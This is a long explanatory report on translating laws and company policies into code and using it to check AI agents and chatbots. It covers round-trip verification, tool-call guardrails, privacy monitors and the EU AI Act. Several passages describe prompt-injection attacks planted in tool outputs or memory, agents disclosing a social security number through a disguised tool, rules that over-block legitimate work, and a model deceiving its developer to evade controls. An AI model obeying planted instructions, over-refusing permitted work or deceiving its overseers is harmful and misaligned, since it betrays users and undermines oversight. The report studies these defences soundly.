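When there is no answer key, one option is to generate several encodings and check whether they agree. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) describe a version of this for mathematics in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A system writes several formal versions of a statement, translates each back into English, and picks one based on how much the versions agree and how closely each translation resembles the original.

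The method is good at catching random slips, such as a missing "not" in one version out of five, but it does little against mistakes that the rule's wording makes likely. If all five versions of the council's school transport rule evaluate "and" before "or", they will agree with each other and probably all be wrong about young children from outside the district.

Suppose each of five versions misreads a certain kind of clause 30% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all five are wrong together on about 1 in 400 of these clauses. If the same wording misleads all of them at once, they are wrong together on 30 in 100, and their agreement looks the same as in the first case.

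Shared mistakes are likely when one model writes every version, because each version comes from the same training and usually the same prompt. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, but those models learn from much of the same text. Even separate teams of people can share a misreading, as the bankruptcy study showed. Disagreement between versions is more informative than agreement, because at least one version must be wrong and a person can then decide what the disputed text means.

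### Round-trip checking

Amrollahi and colleagues developed a different check that also needs no answer key. A model encodes a rule, then translates the code back into English in a separate session without seeing the original text. In a third session, it encodes that English, and a solver determines whether the two encodings are equivalent.

They tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's wildlife code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Every session received the same fixed vocabulary of atoms, close to 200 of them, which a person had drafted, a model had extended and the researchers had edited. This prevented the naming problems of the telecoms experiment. When the two encodings differed, a model diagnosed which of the three steps had gone wrong and redid the work from there, up to three times. These are the shares of rules that passed:

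| Text | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% |
| Traffic rules | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% |
| Wildlife rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% |
| Wildlife rules | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 almost always attributed failures to the first step, whatever had gone wrong. When Claude diagnosed the failures and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the pass rates rose to 91% and 95%.

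A pass does not mean that the encoding is right. Suppose a shop's policy says that its agent may refund more than $200 only if a manager has approved the refund *and* the customer has returned the goods. The model forgets the second condition and writes:

*over 200, not approved ⇒ O(not refund)*

The back-translation is "the agent must not refund more than $200 without a manager's approval", which accurately describes the code. The model encodes this sentence and produces the same rule. The solver confirms that the two encodings are equivalent, but both omit the original condition about returning the goods.

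Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It is systematic because only the first step uses the policy text. If a model carried out the second and third steps perfectly, every encoding would pass, however badly it misread the policy. The check can catch a first-step error only when the error also makes the later steps unstable, for example because the rule is so tangled that the model encodes it differently each time. As models get better at describing code, a pass may become weaker evidence that the encoding matches the policy.

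The study's small human evaluation fits this account. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's encodings against the original rules without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that failed, eight were also faithful and three had a detail wrong, so most failures were false alarms. Four flawed encodings are too few to show that passing makes much difference. More encouragingly, none of the 25 seriously distorted its rule, though the evaluator helped design the system.

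A second, automatic check gives slightly more support. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate program to compare each original rule with its back-translation and flag pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory. Before repair, it flagged 24% of the rules that failed and 15% of those that passed, across both texts and both models. After repair, 378 of the 453 rules passed, up from 258, and the program still flagged 15% of those that passed. Repair therefore doesn't seem to have increased agreement at the expense of meaning. The program is general-purpose and handles legal wording poorly, so its flags are only a rough guide.

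Each rule also went through the process alone, although statutes often define a term or suspend a duty in another section. No repair method could fix some of the rules, including ones with nested "and" and "or" conditions and ones with exceptions whose meaning the back-translation reversed.

Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a test on mathematical statements in which round-trip checking scored 0.65 on F1, which counts both false alarms and missed errors, while another method scored 0.85. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), a paper on software, warns that the round trip does not always reliably show whether the first translation was correct. Its own check compares the two versions clause by clause in both directions to find anything missing or added.

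That comparison would have caught the lost refund condition. A person reading the back-translation next to the policy would have caught it too. The back-translation may be the most useful product of the round trip, because it lets a lawyer who can't read code see that a sentence about returned goods is missing. Some tools for specifying software behaviour already show users a translation of each part of a formula and let them accept or reject it.

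### Correction by experts

From the start, the GDPR experiment had lawyers review the if-then rules and specialists in PROLEG, a logic language for legal reasoning, review the code. The lawyers found the dropped "inter alia" and the invented "mandate". They also found that the model had collected most of the provisions on consent but missed Articles 22 and 49, which deal with explicit consent to automated decisions and to sending data abroad. The study does not report how many errors there were or how long the review took, so it is unclear whether correcting the draft was quicker than writing the rules by hand.

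One of the corrections is debatable. Article 6 permits processing that protects someone's "vital interests", which the model narrowed to interests essential for life or physical integrity. The lawyers objected that private property can also be a vital interest. But recital 46 of the GDPR, part of its official preamble, describes these interests as "essential for the life" of a person, so the model's reading has some support, and other reviewers might not have corrected it.

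Experts also miss errors in a model's translations. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4, in its January 2024 version, translated four legal statements into a formal logic. The author judged and corrected the results along the way, but he noticed three of the model's failures only when writing the paper, although he had designed the framework himself and had only four statements to check. Someone reviewing the hundreds of rules that a model can write in an afternoon would have much less time for each.

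Writing test cases in advance, as suggested earlier for teams of people, would probably help here too, because a lawyer who reads a fluent rule before writing the tests may start to interpret the statute in light of it.

### Older and newer models

Policy2Code, the Georgetown University project mentioned earlier, was an early public trial. In the summer of 2024, twelve teams used language models to encode the rules of American benefits programmes, including food assistance, Medicaid, disability benefits and help with heating bills, according to Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy*. The organisers also ran four experiments of their own, begun as part of the project, on the food assistance and Medicaid policies of seven states. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that models could help generate code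 but needed outside knowledge and human oversight wherever the logic was complex. It also reports that they did better with detailed prompts and simple policies.

That conclusion dates from the GPT-4o period, and at least one of the four experiments used that model. The 2025 telecoms and data breach studies also used GPT-4o or models of about the same age. Later tests used ChatGPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger models than any of these. The published scores therefore probably understate what current models can do. They also can't show how fast models are improving, because each study used its own text and measure.

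Stronger models should make fewer careless errors, such as leaving out a prohibition or using three names for the same atom. They should also follow cross-references through a long statute better, since they can work with more text at once. But they will still have to choose between two defensible readings of "vital interests", and a stronger model may just argue more persuasively for the one it picked. An agency could measure the improvement at little expense by keeping a private set of decided cases, running each new model's encoding on them and recording which verdicts change.

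## Tests of encoded policies as checks on language models

Software can also check an AI system against an encoded policy while the system is running and stop it from breaking the policy. Researchers have built such checks for agents' actions and chatbots' answers. When an agent proposes an action, such as paying a refund, software tests it against the encoded rules before the action takes effect. When a chatbot gives an answer about a policy, a language model translates the answer into logic and a solver tests whether it agrees with the rules.

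### Checking an action before it runs

An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as one that pays out money. A run-time check comes between the agent and the tool:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as "refund $250 for this order to the customer's card".
2. The checker collects the value of every atom in the relevant rules. It takes some from the call itself or from company records, and a language model reads the others out of the conversation.
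3. Ordinary code applies the rules to these values.
4. If the rules permit the call, the tool runs. Otherwise the checker blocks it and usually returns the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes an example check from a simulated online shop, where the credit for a cancelled order must go back to the original payment source. The check runs whenever the agent tries to cancel an order. The agent's call contains the order number and the destination of the money, and a model looks for the payment source in the conversation. If the source and the destination differ, the code blocks the call and returns a message. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

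In most of these systems, a language model writes the rules once, before the agent starts work, but the systems differ in how they check those rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and any policy documents into Cedar, the access-control language from AWS. Cedar's tools reject rules that have faulty syntax, mention fields that do not exist, contradict each other or can never apply. A second model then compares the rules with the text and sends its objections back to the first model for another attempt.

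*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the rules as a Python function, along with a list of conditions that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then runs test cases written by a model. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies the conditions for every input. If the proof fails, the function goes back for repair.

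Bhat and colleagues use Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A model writes a formal specification of each rule, the code that applies it, and a proof that the two agree on every input, so a person has to review only the specification. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also proves its checks on tool calls and describes its guarantees as "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs". Its checks take the agent's earlier actions into account, as a rule such as "refund only after the goods have come back" requires. Cedar evaluates each request separately, which Mondl and colleagues name as a limitation of their own system.

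Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is useful only if the user has confirmed that the generated conditions match the user's intent.

### Where the written rules go wrong

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on that confirmation in *AUTOCEDAR*. Their system has a model break a policy into small statements, each tied to a sentence of the text, for a reviewer to approve one at a time. From the approved statements, the system calculates a *floor*, the requests that the final rules must allow, and a *ceiling*, the most that they may allow. For the shop's refund policy, the floor would include a $250 refund with a manager's approval, and the ceiling would exclude a $250 refund with neither approval nor a fault. A model then writes the rules, and a solver returns a counterexample whenever they reject a request in the floor or allow one outside the ceiling.

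The two bounds catch opposite mistakes. Rules that refuse every refund would stay under the ceiling but fall below the floor, so a system that tests only for forbidden actions would accept them.

Vatsa and colleagues tried this on 200 invented policies, each with a known correct encoding. Their system's rules were equivalent to the correct ones in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the rules directly. The system did not finish in three cases. In the other 19, the rules were wrong but still passed their own floor and ceiling, because the floor or ceiling was also wrong. In 17 of those, the floor included requests that the correct rules refuse, so the finished rules allowed them.

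The vocabulary used to encode a policy can also introduce mistakes. In one example, a musician's app allows members of her band to download an album. If the encoding records only that a user has the role "band member", then members of any band can download it. No later check can detect this, because every check uses the same vocabulary.

The researchers also tested the system on 316 requests drawn from three older requirements documents, on course registration, conference reviewing and health records. It decided 268 correctly, compared with 109 for direct generation. Most of its failures came from requests that its vocabulary could not express. These tests covered only the writing of rules and did not involve an agent. The 200 policies were also more explicit than real ones, because a model had written them from structured specifications.

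### Attacks stopped and work lost

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on working agents with Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the user's request, in a tool's output, or in the agent's memory or planning. They compared it with a language model that received the same information and judged directly whether each action complied with the policy. Both defences cut the success rate of attacks to zero for all four models that powered the agents. They differed in how much of the agents' legitimate work survived:

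| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeed with no defence | Tasks completed with no defence | Tasks completed with a model as judge | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

On this benchmark, encoding the policy did not catch more attacks than asking a model to judge. It did allow more tasks to be completed, probably partly because of how VeriGuard responds to a breach. Miculicich and colleagues kept VeriGuard's rules the same and varied the response, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ending the whole task left no tasks completed. Blocking the offending action gave 38.1% completion, about the same as the judge's 40.2%. Warning the agent and letting it make a new plan raised completion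 to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded. Combining the warning with a block on the individual tool call gave the 63.3% in the table. The researchers did not vary the judge's response, so a judge with equally careful warnings might come close to VeriGuard.

Two smaller tests also counted permitted actions that were blocked by mistake. In one, an agent answered questions about intensive-care patients, and each user's role determined which databases the agent could open. VeriGuard made no mistakes. In the other, rules prohibited certain users from certain activities on the web. With GPT-4o, VeriGuard caught 99% of the violations, but 8.7% of the actions it blocked were permitted. The published figures imply that it blocked roughly one permitted action in twelve. AGrail, a system in which a language model judges actions against a growing list of safety checks, did better overall, catching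 98% of violations with 1% of its blocks mistaken.

Bhat and colleagues report a much larger gain in completed tasks on the telecoms part of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under a written policy. An agent running on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, scored 32.2% without checks and 87.7% with them. The score depends on both reaching the right final result and taking the right actions. The Lean version scored 83.8%, a few points lower, but its proofs saved the work of reviewing the code by hand.

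Only part of that gain came from encoding the policy. Rules from the policy text alone raised the score to 42.1%. Bhat and colleagues then read a small number of the agent's runs and added rules for what had gone wrong, which raised it to 71.1%. For instance, the benchmark expected the agent to add exactly 2GB of data to an account, while the policy allowed at most 2GB. An agent that added 1GB would have complied with the policy but failed the task, so the extra rule matched the agent to the benchmark's expectations without improving compliance. The last 17 points came from a small model that listed the tool calls each customer's request required, so that the system could check that the agent had made them all. This check is useful, but it tests whether the agent finished the task rather than whether it followed the policy.

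The benefit may also shrink as agents improve. On VitaBench, a harder set of tasks with no written policy, the checks raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 17.0% to 23.0%, but raised the stronger GPT-5.4's score only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

Bhat and colleagues did find that their rules wrongly blocked some actions on a third benchmark, AgentSafetyBench, where the policy is a list of general failures to avoid, such as calling tools before obtaining the necessary information. The rules raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, and to 72.3% with extra checks drawn from each user's request. However, the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have done safely. They attribute this to the vague policy, which led to overly cautious rules.

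Mondl and colleagues' results may also include a good deal of this. They worked with MedAgentBench, in which agents handle tasks in medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues encoded the same policy automatically, added some narrower rules from Hong and colleagues' software, and replayed recorded runs through the result. Among runs in which the agent had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules, the new rules blocked 167 of 300 on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on tasks meant to lure the agent into a violation.

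Mondl and colleagues present this as wider coverage of the policy. But the rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, so an agent that behaved this way could have changed almost no records. Two of the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before it changes a record. A live agent could respond to a block by asking for confirmation and then continuing, which a recorded run cannot do. The researchers chose to measure coverage rather than usefulness, and they warn that developers may turn the protection off if the rules are too narrow.

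### Rules that change with feedback

All of these systems fix the rules before the agent starts work. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with no rules and builds them from feedback. A language model turns each action into a record with eight fields, such as who is acting, what data they are using and who will receive it. The rules allow the action, refuse it or do not cover it. After each batch of actions, the system receives the correct verdict for some of them, and a second language model proposes changes to the rules.

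Software tests the proposals and rejects any set of rules in which an "allow" and a "refuse" cover the same action. As in Cedar, the shop's refund limit would have to include the manager's exception. From the remaining proposals, it picks one that balances fixing recent errors against keeping verdicts that were already right.

Even then, a new rule has no effect until enough cases support it. With Nguyen and colleagues' settings, it needs 13 supporting cases if none contradicts it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. This guards against rules that fit only a handful of past cases, and it lets later feedback switch off a bad rule.

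VEPA was tested on three collections of recorded agent actions that people or benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe. By the end, its rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions. On two of the collections, its verdicts earned F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.76 (a perfect score is 1), 0.02 and 0.09 ahead of the best alternative. On all three, it beat a language model judging each action unaided. On a stream that mixed the collections, VEPA scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for two systems in which a model judges actions using notes from past feedback.

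These comparisons include only the actions that VEPA's rules covered, which are probably the more familiar ones. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the uncovered actions to a language model, the combination of rules and model still did best across the whole stream of actions. Because they used recordings, they could not measure the effect on task success.

The system is also limited as a way to verify compliance because its rules come from verdicts, not from a written policy. An outsider could re-run a finding that an agent broke a rule, but would have no text to check the rule itself against. The method would suit a company better if it started with an encoding of the company's actual policy and a person compared each proposed change with the text.

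### Checking a chatbot's answer

A language model first translates the policy into variables and rules that a solver accepts. For each exchange, a model then translates the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into the same variables, and the solver tests the translated answer against the rules.

Suppose a customer writes that she bought a $250 kettle and has no approval from a manager, and the chatbot replies that she can have a refund. The translation is:

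*amount = 250, approved = false; claim: the refund is permitted*

The solver checks whether the claim can be true under the rules and these facts, and whether it can be false. Both are possible because the rules have an exception for faulty goods and nobody has mentioned whether the kettle works. The check should therefore report that the answer holds only if the kettle is faulty. It would reject the answer if the customer had added that the kettle works perfectly, because the claim could not be true, and pass it if she had written that the kettle was broken, because the claim could not be false.

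Identifying the missing fact is more useful than a plain yes or no, because the chatbot can ask the customer about it. *VERAFI* (2025) reports that Amazon sells a version of this approach as Automated Reasoning checks in its Bedrock service. The checks use a method by Bayless and colleagues that keeps a plain-language version beside each formal rule.

An accuracy figure for a check like this can mean several things. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of which agree with the policy, and the check passes 500 of the good answers and five of the bad ones, then 99% of the answers it passes are correct. A company could advertise that as 99% accuracy, even though the check let through 5% of the bad answers and held back 44% of the good ones. A buyer needs all three figures, measured on the buyer's own policy, to know how the check would perform.

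The weak point is the translation of each exchange, because an expert can correct the encoded policy once, but nobody reviews the translations of a thousand chat messages. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), most of them at AWS, tried to train a small, fast model to translate as well as a large one. For each training text, a large model wrote ten translations, and a solver grouped those that meant the same. If one group was much larger than the rest, they used its version. If the vote was closer, the large model chose between the two biggest groups. If the translations were scattered, they merged the top two or discarded the text.

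The small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then learned from the chosen translations. On FOLIO, a collection of short reasoning problems in English, its first attempt was logically equivalent to the reference 44.1% of the time, up from 15.6% before training. For 55.2% of the problems, at least one of ten attempts was right. The small model took about four seconds per translation, a quarter as long as the large model.

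Agreement between attempts did little to identify the correct translation. In another comparison, a translation picked at random was correct 24.1% of the time, and one picked from the largest group of equivalent translations was correct 25.9% of the time.

The 44.1% figure does not estimate how often such a check would be right, because a translation that fails this test can still lead to the right verdict and FOLIO's problems are not company policies. Larger models would presumably translate better, but a check that has to translate every message has far more chances to go wrong than one that reads an amount from a payment call.

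### Checking an agent against a privacy policy

Privacy policies are well suited to encoding because many of them follow the same outline. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) reduces each policy to a list of data types and records how the company collects each type, what the company uses it for, who else receives it and how long the company keeps it. Four language models encode the policy separately, and the system keeps what enough of them agree on. This voting helped with omissions, such as three categories of data in Anthropic's policy that Gemini missed and the other models found.

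While an agent runs on the user's computer, the software monitors data sent to the language model and other services, and detects items such as email addresses. It then tracks each item through the permitted steps. If the policy allows an agent to collect an address directly, use it for the task, share it with Google's workspace service and keep it for 30 days, then sharing it with any other recipient or using it on day 31 is a violation. The software can display or block violations.

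Zheng and colleagues' encoding of OpenAI's policy loses much of the detail about purpose. The policy permits the use of location data for security and to improve the product, with examples such as detecting unusual logins, but the encoding shortens this to "relevant". The original statement limits what the company may do, whereas the encoding leaves the software to decide whether each use is relevant to the user's task. Zheng and colleagues also found statements too vague to encode, such as one that retention periods depend on "a number of factors".

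In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked four agents to search the web for the user's US social security number and save it to a file. All four refused to search when the search tool was labelled accurately. When the researchers disguised it as a tool for saving files, only the agent running on GPT-4o refused. The agents running on DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini went ahead, though DeepSeek's warned the user first. The researchers' software blocked the disclosure in every case.

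However, none of the four companies' privacy policies had an explicit rule about social security numbers. The software blocked them because its designers had added their own rule. Blocking them protects the user and may reflect American law, but it does not show that the agent broke the company's policy. A report of such a block should state whose rule the agent would have broken.

### Getting the facts right

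All these checks also depend on fact extraction, such as a model's decision on whether a customer's message shows that the goods are faulty.

Errors in the rule and in the facts compound. If the rule is right in 95% of cases and the facts are right in 90%, and the errors are independent, both are right in 85.5%. A perfect encoding would raise this only to 90%, whereas perfect facts would raise it to 95%. Some of the other 14.5% of cases would still get the right verdict. For example, a mistake about whether a $50 kettle works makes no difference, because the policy allows that refund either way.

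When the outcome depends on a fact the model must judge, a 10% error rate can cause many wrong refusals. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for more than $200 without approval and report a fault, and 900 of them are telling the truth. A model that judges 90% of both true and false reports correctly refuses 90 honest customers and 90 dishonest ones, so half of its refusals are wrong. It also pays ten dishonest customers. These errors are unlikely to be random, because people who want a refund can learn which descriptions work.

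Checks can be accurate when they use facts that a computer has already recorded. Bhat and colleagues compared the values that their checks used with the true ones and found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, because the software reads the fields of a call directly, without a model interpreting them. A small language model also made no errors in 398 values from customers' messages, such as a phone number or the country someone was in, though with that sample size the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Replacing the small model with GPT-5.4 left the agent's score unchanged.

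Customers had stated all of those values outright. Judging what a message means is harder, as Lyu and Rahmani found when they compared a model's readings of chatbot requests with those of human raters. Even a model that reads "my kettle is broken" correctly will record something false if the kettle works.

A program can exactly check a rule over logged values, such as "no refund over $200 without an approval in the manager's account", if the log is accurate and the rule matches the policy. When a rule depends on interpretation, such as "no refund over $200 unless the goods are faulty", the check is only as reliable as the judgement of whether the goods are faulty. A shop can make the second check exact by requiring a warehouse worker to inspect the goods and record any fault, but this changes the policy, because customers now have to return the goods and wait.

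The designers also have to decide what happens when a fact is missing. In Bhat and colleagues' system, a check that lacks a value does nothing and the agent carries on. If nobody had established whether the kettle was faulty, a check built this way could let the refund through. Mondl and colleagues' system blocks the action whenever the check itself fails. VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value. A rule that allows an action unless the data is confidential therefore also allows it when the parser could not determine whether the data is confidential, unless the rule explicitly excludes "unknown". For an irreversible action such as a payment, blocking is usually safer, though it causes more wrong refusals.

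Imperfect facts do not make a check useless. Bhat and colleagues analysed this with a simple model in which an agent that is complying breaks the policy at each step with probability *d*, and one that is not complying returns to compliance with probability *g*. Over a long task, it complies for this share of the steps:

*g ÷ (d + g)*

If an agent's chances of leaving compliance and of returning to it are both 0.1 per step, its long-run share of compliant steps is 50%. If a check catches 90% of violations and its feedback corrects 80% of those, the chance of returning to compliance rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the share rises to 0.73 ÷ 0.83, or 88%. Suppose the check also raises false alarms on 20% of compliant steps, and half of these lead the agent into a violation. The chance of leaving compliance becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the share falls to 80%, still much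 better than with no check. But the calculation ignores the legitimate work that the false alarms prevent.

An outsider could verify an agent's record by re-running the verdicts, which is enough for atoms from logs. For atoms that a model judged, people would also need to read a random sample of the original messages and count how often they disagree with the model. Two hundred messages would be enough to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 2%.

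## Encoding the laws that apply to AI

The checks in the previous section mostly tested AI systems against company policies. A company cannot reword a statute to make it easier to encode, as it can with its own policies. Most duties in AI law fall on the company behind an AI system, so a checker needs the system's logs and facts about the company, such as when its staff learned of an accident.

### Eight provisions from the EU and California

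The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, with separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The EU amended it in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The wording of most provisions below follows the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The wording of Article 73 follows Springlex's unofficial copy of the original text, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). The last law covered is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as the state enacted it in September 2025.

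| Provision | Content | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | A model whose training took more than 10^25 operations presumably has "high impact capabilities" | Records |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers keep a high-risk system's documentation for ten years | Records |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it | Records, if the event is a serious incident |
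| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Definition of "serious incident" | A human judgement on each event |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Records and a human judgement on each person |
| California act | Developers report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Records and a human judgement on each event |
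| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Judgement throughout |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems take "appropriate" measures against risks | Judgement throughout |

The eight provisions were hand-picked to show the range, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of either law software could check. Another reader might sort some of them differently.

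The laws' start dates already complicate the encoding. Articles 9, 14 and 18 concern high-risk systems. Their duties now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the preamble of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 73 is in a different chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so it probably binds nobody yet. A program that encoded Article 73 alone would flag breaches by companies that have no duty to report, much like a program that left out the transitional provision in the Korean company law.

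### Provisions that need only records

The presumption in Article 51 takes one line of code. The classification that depends on it takes more:

- training compute > 10^25 ⇒ high-impact capabilities
- high-impact capabilities ⇒ systemic risk
- Commission accepts the provider's counter-arguments ⇒ not systemic risk

The last rule overrides the one before it. "Systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most capable models, whose developers have extra duties such as adversarial testing. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold into this category. So although software can compute the presumption from records, the final classification may depend on a Commission decision.

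The EU threshold of 10^25 operations may also change, so an encoding has to store it with a date. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a page on the Commission's site, the Commission has to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and expressly counts later fine-tuning. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but not the California act.

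Article 18 is simpler, because a program only has to compare the date a system went on the market with the dates of the stored documents. But the 2026 amendments require the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product safety laws already protect people equally well, and some of the Act's duties, including this one, may be reduced there.

A program can easily calculate the 15-day deadline in Article 73 once it has a starting date. Suppose a complaint about a system arrives on 3 March, an engineer concludes on 20 March that the system caused serious harm, and the provider reports it on 30 March. If the provider became aware when the complaint arrived, the report was due on 18 March and is 12 days late. If it became aware on 20 March, the report is on time. Springlex also lists a two-day limit for incidents that seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, where a dispute about the starting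 date would matter even more.

### Provisions that need a human judgement first

A "serious incident" is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose hospital software gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies after waiting four hours with a condition that might have been fatal anyway. The death is recorded, but a doctor or investigator has to decide whether the software indirectly led to it. Once that person has decided, the program can apply the deadline.

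Article 14(5) requires judgement that takes less work. At least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately confirm a system's match between, say, someone's face and a database before a company acts on it. An employer can decide once who is competent, and software can then check thousands of matches against that list. Article 12 helps by requiring these systems to log who verified each result. However, two names in a log are not proof that the second person looked at the picture before clicking "confirm".

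The two-person rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where applying it is disproportionate under EU or national law. An encoder therefore has to look outside the Act for part of the rule.

California's reporting duty again combines dates that are easy to encode with a definition that is hard to encode. One type of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Logs might reveal the deception, but someone has to assess how much the risk has increased.

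### "Appropriate" and "acceptable"

Article 9 requires "appropriate and targeted" measures that leave a risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgement. An encoding could contain little more than the condition "the remaining risk is acceptable", which, like an instruction to act reasonably, leaves open what counts as meeting it.

Software can still check some of the steps around the judgement. Providers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. A program can confirm that the provider set the threshold before the test and that the result meets it. But if the provider of a tool for screening job applications allows it to reject up to 30% of suitable candidates, a result of 25% passes, and only a person can decide whether 30% was appropriate.

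Article 55 covers much the same reports as Article 73 but requires them "without undue delay", which gives a program no number of days to count. This vaguer duty has applied since August 2025.

Technical standards could make more of the Act computable, because a system that meets a published European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. These standards may be easier to encode than Article 9 itself. If so, the program will only apply the judgement of the committee that wrote each standard.

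Where no standard exists, a court may have to decide. Blycha and colleagues point to the lawsuit California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. No encoding of either law could have settled whether those safeguards were adequate.

### DAPRECO's encoding of the GDPR

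The largest relevant encoding covers the GDPR, which applies to AI systems whenever they process personal data. DAPRECO, a University of Luxembourg project, translated provisions of the GDPR into 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules, according to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A constitutive rule defines a term, for example that anyone who has signed an employment contract is an employee. A permission can then use that definition, for example that employees may enter the office. Almost two thirds of DAPRECO's rules are definitions of this kind.

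DAPRECO's logic can express time, nested conditions and events that refer to other events, but its formulas are hard to read. Its designers give the example of a rule that anyone who is blond or is not wearing a tie must leave the room, which becomes a formula with eight variables when written in full.

The encoding is difficult for lawyers to check. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos report in *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text* that even computing experts needed the formulas explained several times. A reader cannot tell from a formula's syntax whether it expresses an obligation or a permission, and the logic splits some duties into two nearly identical formulas.

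They propose translating each formula into readable text and asking lawyers five questions about it. For example, the lawyers would say whether an obligation in the article is also an obligation in the formula, and what is missing or wrong. They tried two readable formats on legal experts. The experts unanimously found one of the formats understandable. Software did part of the translation and a person finished it by hand.

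DAPRECO produced a large, freely available set of rules and a promising way to check them, but Bartolini and colleagues left validation of the whole encoding for later, so lawyers had not yet confirmed it as a whole. Applying the rules also requires facts, such as whether a person gave consent freely, and the GDPR experiment with PROLEG showed how easily an encoder can turn that question into the wrong test.

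### The Wolfram Language proposal

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language* is a 2026 paper that proposes encoded rules as a way to govern AI systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Its author rebuilt the core of DAPRECO's logic in Wolfram Language, a commercial programming language, and wrote a contract for an imaginary robot guard dog. The contract reads, in part:

- The dog must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, or else its maker receives a poor rating.
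- The dog must stay within 200 metres of the home.
- The dog may use its taser.

The author tested the code on five situations, such as a person 80 metres away at night, and the rules gave the expected results in all five. The original tests had reported failures because of mistakes in the tests.

The code still differs from the contract. It contains no poor rating and never reports a breach when the dog fails to stop an intruder, so only the 200-metre rule can produce a violation. The contract permits the taser without conditions, but the code permits it only if an undefined condition is true, and the author set that condition to "true" or "false" by hand. An auditor who relied on this code could not detect a breach of the dog's main duty.

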